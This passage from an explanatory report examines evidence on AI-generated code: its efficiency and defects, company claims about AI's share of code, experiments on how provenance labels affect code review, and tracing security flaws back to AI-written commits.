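The study then tracked individual functions in production, comparing those that were largely AI-generated with those that people had mostly typed. It measured each function's share of its application's processor time and memory. By early 2026, the share of processor time had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the mostly human-typed ones. For memory, the figures were 1.36 and 1.25.

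The reported rise of 5% to 8% in compute use comes from dividing these figures (1.31 ÷ 1.25 is about 1.05). It is the extra growth in compute use of AI-heavy functions relative to human ones, so Google's computing bill did not necessarily rise by that much. If AI-heavy functions used a tenth of an application's processor time, an extra 5% would add about 0.5% to the application's total.

Tran and colleagues began with about 25,000 AI-heavy and 12,000 human-typed functions, then matched them by how much programmers had edited them, which left about 6,000 in each group. Matching rules out the explanation that heavily edited functions grow faster whoever writes them, but it can't account for differences that nobody measured. For example, if programmers used agents mostly for new features, and more customers began to use those features during the year, the functions would consume more processor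 time even if a person had written identical code.

Task difficulty, the programmer's experience and a team's review habits could distort the other comparisons in a similar way. The authors acknowledge that even with their adjustments, the results don't estimate the effect of AI. A stronger test would randomly assign similar tasks to people with and without a model, then follow the code for a year.

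The unnecessary copies and hand-written loops flagged in the warnings are a plausible mechanism, since they can use more memory and processor time. Production profiles also support this explanation, as the share of processor time spent directly in the functions' own code rose slightly for AI-heavy functions and fell for human ones. It is reasonable to treat the model's coding style as a likely contributor, though the size of its effect is unknown.

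The data also pools different models from across a year and can't be split into early completion tools and later agents, so its average may be a poor guide to code from the models programmers use at the end of 2026.

### Telling the model what to avoid

Tran and colleagues also tested whether feedback could reduce the inefficiencies. They chose 50 C++ functions that each had at least one of the targeted warnings, removed their bodies and asked a coding agent to rewrite them. The agent worked first with a basic prompt, then with general advice, and finally with advice about the specific types of inefficiency. They ran each function three times under each of these conditions, which produced 450 versions before they excluded any that failed validation.

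| Code | Targeted warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | – |
| Basic prompt | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General advice | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Specific advice | 1.12 | 0.385 |

The fall from 1.26 to 1.12 is the 11.1% reduction that the paper highlights. It amounts to about seven fewer warnings over 50 functions, in a laboratory test rather than in production.

The efficiency score compares each new version with the original. A version scores 1 if it used less processor work and memory overall, 0.5 if it was about equal and 0 if it was worse. Specific advice raised the agent's average by 31% to 0.385, which is still below 0.5, so the rewritten functions were worse than the originals more often than they were better.

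### Labelled commits in public projects

Outside researchers don't have Google's logs, so Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub projects for commits openly attributed to an AI tool. A commit qualified if its account name, author name or email address belonged to a known tool, or if its message had a "Co-authored-by" line naming one. They kept projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and analysed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. The final dataset has 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin across 6,299 projects.

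The researchers ran the same code checkers on the files just before and after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced by the commit if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's librealsense project but never defined the constant. The program failed at that line until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

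The team found 484,366 issues. About 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% were correctness issues and 5% were security issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, so those that did averaged more than 17 each. The share that introduced an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but developers may use these tools for different work.

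AI commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 new security issues for each one removed. The Google study found slightly fewer correctness warnings in AI-generated code than in human code. Both results can be true, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones, which may also add more such issues than they fix.

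Of the issues that the team could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, and 22.8% for those older than nine months, so it doesn't fall steadily with age. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deleted the whole file, so the other 77% were not all deliberate fixes. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether a model's mistakes last longer than a person's.

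Two authors checked samples by hand. About 86% of the sampled issues were real, and the survival label was right in about 85% of cases. All 99 commits they could check carried evidence of the tool the dataset named. But they relied on the same metadata for this check, so they couldn't tell how much of a commit the model wrote or whether the tool label was false, as some of VS Code's Copilot credits were.

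### How missing labels could bias the result

Many developers use a model without labelling its code, as the Linux kernel's experience suggests. Labelled commits may therefore be better or worse than AI-assisted code in general. Agents that commit under their own account always leave a trace, while a programmer who carefully rewrites a suggestion may not, which would make labelled commits look worse. But a contributor who hasn't checked the model's code may hide its origin to avoid scrutiny, which would make them look better.

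Suppose a quarter of AI-assisted commits have a label and 9% of those introduce an issue. The overall rate for AI-assisted commits is then 6% if 5% of the unlabelled ones introduce an issue, and 13.5% if 15% do.

Missing labels would also distort a comparison with human code, which is why Liu and colleagues didn't attempt one. If 10% of AI-assisted commits and 6% of purely human ones introduced an issue, but half of the unlabelled commits were AI-assisted, the unlabelled group would have a rate of 8%, and the measured difference would shrink from four percentage points to two. Logs kept during writing avoid much of this problem, but few outsiders can inspect them.

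### Anthropic's 90%

The share of code that companies attribute to AI has risen quickly. Google and Microsoft each put it at over 20% of new code in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. Anthropic credits its model Claude with over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). That figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell stock to the public.

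The filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't specify how much of the generated code reached production without human edits.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May. The company considers this a cautious count, because its attribution records have gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code.

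| Company and period | Unit | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | Submitted code with known origin | 68.62% |
| Google, March 2026, C++ only | Changes that are mostly AI-generated | 59.69% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines merged into production | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | "Contributions", undefined | Over 90% |

Claude's share may have grown between May and September, or the filing may use the broader count. The choice of count can change the figure a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share of merged lines at about 50%, but closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that someone ran only once.

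Anthropic's figures for output have a similar problem. In June the company reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Montoro reports that the filing puts the average for the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have jumped within a few months, but an average can also rise sharply when a few engineers run many agents, while a typical engineer's output changes less.

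Anthropic's evidence on quality is mainly its employees' judgement. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. This evidence is weaker than Google's count of warnings, but it concerns newer models.

The two figures in the filing also show why code that isn't credited to a model isn't necessarily handwritten. If output was 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an average engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to type that much more code themselves. Claude's share may have been closer to 98%, or much of the rest may reflect code generators and gaps in the attribution records.

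## Whether knowing the origin changes how people review

Google's reviewers left more comments on AI-generated changes, but those changes were larger and contained different code. The comparison can't show whether knowing that a model wrote the code affects how people review it. Researchers test this by giving people the same code under different labels.

These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: the reviewer's opinion of the author, their willingness to approve the change, the effort they spend and the errors they catch. Suppose a reviewer sees "Assisted-by: LLM" on the invoice function described earlier. The label might lower their opinion of the developer and lead them to read for half a minute longer, but they might still approve the change without noticing that line 4 now drops every item bought singly, which makes the customer's bill wrong.

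### Two small early experiments

For *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram, Hong and colleagues asked ten computer science students to accept or reject six patches to a Java charting library while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Few programmers used language models at the time, so the machine author was jGenProg, a program that repairs bugs automatically. Each student saw three patches credited to jGenProg and three credited to an invented programmer, regardless of who had written them.

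The students looked more at the code when a patch had the human name, and more at the tests when it had the program's name. They rated the human-labelled patches as more readable but the machine-labelled ones as better overall. Acceptance, accuracy and time did not differ significantly between the labels. But with only 30 reviews under each label, acceptance rates would have had to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

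Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs with faulty code from GitHub Copilot. They told only half of the participants where the code came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others. The informed group also reported more effort and spent about 23% longer looking at the material. They used the editor's search functions more often (4.6 times per task compared with 2.8), although that difference could be due to chance.

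Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants never realised that a model had written the code, even though some of its mistakes were strange. The zoo program gave a lion feathers, and the path-finding program had the expected test answers typed into it. But 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot, and programmers today would probably suspect a model sooner.

Some of the informed group's extra fixes may have come from Copilot rather than from closer attention. Participants could ask Copilot for help with the repairs, and the informed group seems to have done so almost twice as often.

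### What reviewers think of the author

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those who believed their colleague had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, but the rating of the code did not change significantly. The competence rating fell by 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male authors. Competence ratings from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves fell by 0.90 points, while those from reviewers who had adopted them did not change significantly.

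Engineers seem to anticipate this penalty. In a related survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected little damage to their manager's opinion of them had adopted the company's AI assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot. In HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, advises against forcing people to disclose AI use, because some would avoid the tools and others would lie. Linux maintainers had similar worries about the "Assisted-by" trailer.

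Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets. For each snippet, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was listed as a Level 1 engineer, the lowest grade, or a Principal engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. But reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the listed author was a Level 1 engineer rather than a Principal engineer.

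The commit message didn't highlight the AI disclosure, and the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. Some did, since 12% of the written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% on other code. Overlooked labels would make a real penalty look smaller. The Microsoft results are compatible with a penalty of up to about 0.27 standard deviations on the scale that Acar and colleagues used, just below the 0.31 in the earlier experiment. If a fifth of the reviewers missed the label, the penalty among the rest could be as large as about 0.34 (0.27 ÷ 0.8), and the two experiments' results would be consistent.

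The Microsoft study also left the author's gender ambiguous, so it couldn't test whether disclosing AI use hurts women more than men. Its participants all worked for one company, and 97.8% of them used AI to write code.

Outside programming, the penalty seems more persistent. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people trusted authors less for disclosing AI use, even when the AI had only proofread the work.

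### Whether reviewers approve the change

A reviewer can think less of an author and still accept the code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The researchers labelled the suggestion as coming from a person or an AI, and varied whether it was correct and how complex the code was. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. The study could have missed a small effect, but its sample was more than ten times as large as that of either early experiment.

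An earlier brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues did find that its 37 student participants accepted changes less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes this association as small and notes that the changes were attributed to an automated repair tool, not a modern coding agent.

Reviewers say they are far stricter than the larger experiment suggests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI.

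| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |

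About 61% also said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes. Their lower confidence in tests makes sense if a model wrote both the code and its tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

In the experiment with 385 participants, Singh and colleagues varied only the label, while the survey's respondents were thinking of real pull requests, which may be longer and less well explained when an agent writes them. Respondents also compared the two kinds of author directly, which may have encouraged them to report a difference, although they could answer that there was none. And people don't always review the way they say they do.

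In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues report more answers, apparently from the same 239 people, so the paper isn't independent confirmation. Respondents didn't automatically reject AI-authored changes. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A label with only the model's name doesn't give reviewers any of this information.

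### How much effort they spend

Reviewers seem to look longer at code they believe a model wrote. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all the original code before AI assistants were common, but the researchers marked some segments as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. The mark was a highlighted comment with a date and the supposed prompt. Some participants saw a given segment with the mark, and others saw it without.

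Participants looked at a 25-line segment for about 15 seconds longer when it had the mark, an increase of 60%. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, the mark added about 5 seconds, or 33%. It made little difference on segments that took less than 20 seconds to read.

The eye's jumps between resting points stayed about the same length, and the researchers conclude from this that participants read for longer but no more thoroughly. That inference is debatable, because someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length but has still read them more carefully.

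Twenty of the participants said they judged marked and unmarked code by the same criteria. One of them soon decided that "it's all code". The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic.

Some of the extra time may have come from the prompt rather than from the word "AI". Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either to check the code against it or to understand what the code was for. Several went back and forth between the two, and one asked the supposed author whether a mismatch was intentional. Reviewers who see only a trailer have no prompt to compare the code with.

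Records from real projects also suggest that people put more effort into reviewing code written by AI. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations on GitHub, each attached to a particular block of changed code. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an agent had written the code than when a person had.

This difference doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the origin, because the agents' code may have needed more discussion whoever reviewed it. Zhong and colleagues also identified the author by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted model-written code as human if a person submitted it. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The dataset contains only blocks that someone commented on, so it can't show how often reviewers approve an agent's work without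 commenting. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite another repository study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all.

A large volume of generated code could cancel out any extra care reviewers take with each change. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that the amount of code has grown while the number of reviewers hasn't. One predicts that without automated help, teams will have to "accept that human review becomes performative". These are opinions rather than measurements, but most experiments leave out this pressure by giving each participant a few short files and plenty of time.

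### Whether they catch more errors

Extra effort is useful only if it leads reviewers to catch more mistakes. One way to measure this is over-compliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions. The opposite mistake, under-compliance, is the rejection of correct ones. As rates, they are

over-compliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

under-compliance = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

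An experiment needs both figures to show whether a label improves judgement. The numbers below are invented to show why.

| Situation | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| The label makes reviewers more suspicious | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| The label makes reviewers more perceptive | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Over-compliance falls from 40% to 30% with either kind of label. But the suspicious reviewers also reject ten more good suggestions, so they are no better at telling good ones from bad.

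Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. They found no evidence that labelling a suggestion as human or AI made a difference, or that it changed the effect of complexity. If a review tool has room for only one warning, it may therefore be more useful to flag complex code than AI-written code.

The best evidence that labels help is still the higher repair rate in the study by Tang and colleagues. But their participants had 20 minutes to find and fix bugs in each program, whereas a reviewer often has to decide quickly whether anything is wrong. The difference between the groups was also only just statistically significant, with 14 people in each. Bertram and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, but their study was too small to rule one out.

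Two of the newer studies used code with planted bugs but did not make detecting them a main outcome. Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Butler and colleagues used three snippets with two to four bugs each, but their main results are ratings and comment counts. Some participants rated even the faulty snippets without leaving a comment, so the researchers began to require at least one.

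Jarmak points out that a provenance label doesn't verify anything. It may give a reviewer a reason to check the work, but someone still has to run the code or work through the critical case.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in more than their sample size.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Supposed author | Position of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Repair program or programmer | Bug report with the patch |
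| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Copilot, or no information | Explained before the tasks |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | Engineer with or without AI | Description of the code |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 participants | AI or person | Suggested revision |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Engineer with or without AI | Commit message |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | AI tool, or no information | Highlighted segments in the file |

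A label's relevance depends on what the reviewer is asked to judge. Someone rating an engineer's skill can reasonably wonder how much of the work was the engineer's own. The label is less necessary for deciding whether a revision is correct, because the reviewer can examine the revision itself. This would explain why the engineers in the study by Acar and colleagues lowered their opinion of the author but not of the code.

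How visible the disclosure was could explain some of the differences in effort. Tang and colleagues told participants that Copilot had written the code, and Khojah and colleagues highlighted the segments in the editor. Both studies found that people looked longer. The Microsoft disclosure was one part of a short commit message, much like a real trailer, and had no detectable effect on the number of comments. To get reviewers to react, a tool probably has to show the label beside the code.

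Familiarity with AI is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement about competence. The penalty in the study by Acar and colleagues came from people who hadn't adopted AI, and there were hardly any such people at Microsoft. But in the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests trusted them only slightly more than others did, and the trend was barely detectable. Perhaps using an assistant makes people more relaxed about colleagues who do the same, while reviewing many pull requests from agents gives them new reasons for doubt.

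Reviewers may also be influenced by how independently the AI is said to have worked. Butler and colleagues described an engineer who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. The brain-imaging study presented the machine as working alone, and the survey described a change generated mostly by AI. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, against 14.6% for a human-authored one. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, argue that people trust a human who discloses AI use less than an AI that does the same task alone, because the human's use of AI makes it unclear who did what. No one seems to have varied all these conditions in a single experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

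### Labels on parts of a file

Nearly all of these studies label a whole patch, snippet or suggestion, so they are evidence about commit trailers and disclosure sentences, but not about the line-by-line records that coding tools now keep. A reviewer who sees that a model wrote lines 1 to 3 and a person changed line 4 might look first at where the model's lines meet the person's edit.

Khojah and colleagues come closest, because they marked segments of 2 to 25 lines inside files that were otherwise unmarked. But each segment was supposedly written entirely by the model, and none showed a person's correction within a generated line, like the one-character edit to the invoice function. The researchers also measured attention only to the marked segments, not to the code around them.

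To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in both the model's spans and the human edits, then show reviewers the file with no labels, one label for the whole file, or a label on every span. Counting the errors found in each place would show whether detailed labels help reviewers find more errors overall or only shift their attention from one place to another. Jarmak advises teams to decide which review decision a label should influence and then use the smallest unit that survives their normal workflow, but without such a test, teams have to guess which unit that decision needs.

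### Clinicians and lawyers

Physicians often miss errors in AI drafts of messages to patients. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. About two thirds or more of the physicians missed each error, and physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited more than a third of the time.

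All of these physicians knew that the drafts came from an AI, so the study shows that knowing the origin is not enough to make people catch errors. It can't show whether the knowledge helped, because no comparison group reviewed the same drafts with a nurse's or colleague's name on them.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. As in the experiments with code, the label changed some physicians' opinion of the advice but did not protect them from its mistakes. However, the physicians were using the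 advice to make their own diagnosis, not checking a note before signing it.

Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found that patients were slightly less satisfied with a reply to a medical question when they were told that AI had drafted it. This matters for the disclosures that hospitals add to such messages, but patients can't be expected to find clinical errors in the replies.

For lawyers, the closest experiment is *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), by Harasta, Novotná and Savelka. They asked 75 lawyers to judge the correctness and language of legal documents, and varied whether the documents were described as written by a person or an AI. The lawyers clearly preferred the ones they believed a person had written. The study measured the lawyers' opinions, not their ability to find errors. A court that requires disclosure so that the other side will check citations more carefully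 would need a different experiment to find out whether this works, such as one that puts the same invented case into two copies of a brief and labels only one copy as AI-drafted.

### When a model wrote most of the text

When nearly everything is labeled, the label does little to help a reviewer decide where to look. The Microsoft results fit this argument, since the engineers, almost all of whom use AI, didn't react measurably to its disclosure. The survey fits it less well, because people who had reviewed many AI-authored changes still reported much lower trust in them. Reviewers may therefore keep caring about the label, but their limited time is the harder problem.

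Suppose a reviewer has a fixed time for a document and spends 60% longer on each labelled line than on each unlabelled one, the largest difference that Khojah and colleagues found. If f is the share of lines with a label, then compared with reading every line equally,

time on a labelled line = 1.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6f)

time on an unlabelled line = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6f)

| Share of lines labelled as AI | Labelled line | Unlabelled line |
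|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% more time | 6% less time |
| 50% | 23% more time | 23% less time |
| 90% | 4% more time | 35% less time |

When few lines are labeled, reviewers pay much more attention to the model's lines and only slightly less to the rest. When 90% of the lines are labeled, roughly the proportion in a note from an ambient scribe, reviewers pay almost no extra attention to the model's text and spend a third less time reading the clinician's own words, which would include "denies". Reviewers who can take as long as they need might avoid this trade-off, but few clinicians have that much time.

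Reviewers may pay less attention to unlabelled text, which is a particular risk where many labels are missing. Most participants in Tang and colleagues' study who weren't told the origin didn't suspect a model, so a reviewer may well treat unlabelled text as human. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false news headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Code reviewers may not react in the same way, since they know that human code has bugs too.

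A rough calculation suggests that a small drop in care with unlabelled text could cancel out the benefit of labels. Suppose labels help reviewers find an extra 13% of the errors in labelled text, about the difference Tang and colleagues found between their two groups. If labelled text contains half of all errors, reviewers still find more errors overall as long as the share they find in unlabelled text falls by less than 13 percentage points. If labelled text contains only a tenth of the errors, as it might in a project where few contributors disclose AI use, a fall of 1.5 points is enough to cancel out the gain.

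If text were marked "unknown" when no tool recorded its origin, as the Agent Trace format allows, reviewers would be less likely to mistake a gap in the record for a sign that a person wrote the text. But in a project with poor records, most lines would be marked "unknown", and reviewers would probably learn to ignore that label too.

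## Tracing an error back to the edit that caused it

Reviewers miss errors whether or not they know a model wrote the text. When someone later notices the damage, an investigator has to work backwards from the error to the edit that introduced it, using authorship records as evidence.

Suppose an accountant finds that some bills from the invoice function are too low. A developer runs the function on an order for a single lamp, gets a total of zero and traces the fault to line 4. The Git history shows which commit last changed that line, and a tracking tool's log or a commit trailer may show whether an agent made the change. If an agent did, the developer needs the conversation to see what someone asked it to do. The review page shows who approved the change, and a search of the rest of the code shows whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere.

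The order of these steps matters. A developer who first asks whether AI wrote the function will learn that an agent wrote nearly all of it, and may stop there and miss a person's one-character edit, which caused the fault.

| Question | Code | Clinical note | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which span is wrong? | Failing test | Recording, or a later finding | The cited case or statute |
| Which edit introduced it? | Git history | Draft compared with the signed note | Saved versions |
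| Who or what made that edit? | Line-level log or trailer | Draft or edit log | Saved chat, or the lawyers' memory |
| What had the model been given? | Stored conversation | Recording, transcript and any older notes the scribe used | Prompt and uploaded documents |
| Who reviewed it? | Approvals and review comments | Signature, perhaps with timing data | Record of the citation check, if the firm kept one |
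| Does the same fault exist elsewhere? | Search of other code | Later notes, letters and other drafts from the same software | Other filings with material from the same source |

### From a security advisory to a commit

Researchers at Georgia Tech have traced published security flaws in this way since 2025. Their Vibe Security Radar starts from advisories, public notices that describe a flaw in a program. Many have a CVE number, a standard identifier for the flaw.

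The software first looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub. It then runs blame on the version just before the fix to find the commits that last edited the lines the fix changed. *Between the Commits* (2026) calls this technique SZZ. Next, it searches those commits for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author trailer or a bot's email address. It ignores bots that do only routine jobs, such as updating a project's libraries.

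Finally, a language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether each commit with an AI signature introduced it. This check is meant to avoid blaming an agent that only worked on the same file.

If the invoice bug were a security flaw, the fix would change the 1 in line 4 back to a 0. Blame on that line would lead to the developer's own small commit. That commit has no AI signature, so the Radar would correctly leave the flaw out.

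A squash would hide that commit. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* documentation describes a partial remedy, in which the software retrieves the original commits of a squashed pull request from GitHub. But the developer in the invoice example squashed the commits on their own computer, so GitHub never received the originals. The Radar would find only one commit, containing an AI trailer and the faulty line, and the model would have little evidence that the agent didn't cause the error.

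The researchers have also changed the final check. The project's method page lists a small Google model for this step, while the dashboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the verifier for recent cases. According to the developers' notes for *Vibe Security Radar*, a single model that can inspect the repository has replaced a vote among three models. Cases from different months may therefore have passed different tests.

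### What 74 cases mean

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard had confirmed 74 flaws by 20 March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 of them were critical and 25 high in severity, and that about 18 dated from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* counts 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. With the 18 from 2025, these add up to 74, so the March figure seems to cover only about three weeks. A later version of the dashboard lists 78 cases up to 24 March.

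The monthly figures rise steeply, but they date each flaw by its disclosure, which may come long after the commit. They therefore don't measure how quickly models add flaws to software. About 20 of the 74 cases, including five of the ten most recent on the dashboard, come from OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Part of the increase could be due to a burst of attention to OpenClaw from security researchers.

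Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but whose developers have removed most traces of the tools. If models had written the faulty code in half of those 300 cases, the Radar would have found about one in seven or eight of the AI-written ones. That fits his estimate, but nobody has measured how many of the 300 cases came from AI-written code, and other projects may remove fewer traces.

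The dashboard also undercounts because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it covers have a fixing commit that the software can use. If AI-written flaws were equally common among the rest, the count would rise from 78 to about 325, and that estimate doesn't account for missing signatures.

Zhao told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the researchers had found no sign of AI in the remaining cases, but that humans had not necessarily written them. Dividing 74 by the number of advisories gives 0.2%, which is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of security flaws that AI causes.

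Georgia Tech SSLab calls its count of 74 a "strict lower bound", which would be true only if every confirmed case were correct. An early screening step has a precision of about 80%, so about one in five of the cases it passes on is wrong. The documentation gives no error rate for the more thorough investigation that follows. That investigation also uses a looser standard, since AI-written code need only have helped cause the flaw, not introduced it alone. The true number is still very probably higher than 74, because the number of missed cases looks much larger than any plausible number of false ones.

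Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* reports that 49 of the 74 cases involved Claude Code and 15 involved GitHub Copilot. Zhao's main explanation is that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. If two tools each caused 100 flaws, but one signed 90% of its commits and the other 10%, the Radar would find about 90 flaws from the first and 10 from the second. Claude Code is also popular, and Zhao put its share of public GitHub commits in February at over 4%. The figures therefore don't show which tool writes safer code.

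### Where the trail breaks

The `git blame` command shows only the last commit that changed each line, so it can identify the wrong source of an error. If an agent writes an unsafe line and a person later renames a variable in it, the command can attribute the line to the person. An agent can likewise be listed for a person's unsafe line after renaming a variable in it.

The Radar can correct only one of these two mistakes. It uses a model to check the cause only for commits with an AI signature, so it can rule out the agent that renamed a variable. It doesn't re-examine the person's commit, so the agent's unsafe line is not counted. These mistakes may be common, because *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes than comparable human ones, and each change can make blame stop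 too early.

Blame can't trace an error if the fix changes no existing lines. Zhao describes agents that build a whole feature without authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The fix may only add the missing check. An investigator then has to decide where the check should have been and who was responsible for putting it there. That is a judgement about the program's design, which can't be read from blame or an authorship log.

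Other flaws never receive a public fix, especially in closed-source software. Advisories can also be false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws reported from one GitHub repository, although they had reached the US government's database. The Radar's requirement for a fixing commit should exclude most such cases, because there is no real flaw to fix.

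If the commit has no AI signature, the person who fixed the bug may still know where it came from. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched public commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search returned 914 candidates, which the researchers read by hand. This method can find faults from tools that leave no trace, but it relies on the programmer's memory and honesty, and blaming Copilot is less embarrassing than admitting one's own mistake.

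Zhao's team plans to recognise AI-written code by its style instead. That would extend the search to unsigned commits, but existing code detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar code. A case identified by style would be much weaker evidence than one identified by a signature, so it would be best to report the two separately.

### The Moonwell price error

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on several blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as security for a loan in another. If the deposit's value falls too far, outsiders can repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit in return. This is called liquidation. The service gets its prices from an oracle, a program that supplies market data.

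On 15 February 2026 Moonwell activated new oracle settings. One of them covered cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether at the time. Its price should have been

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

or about 1.12 × 1,960, which is roughly $2,200. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, explains that the oracle used only the first number and reported a price of $1.12.

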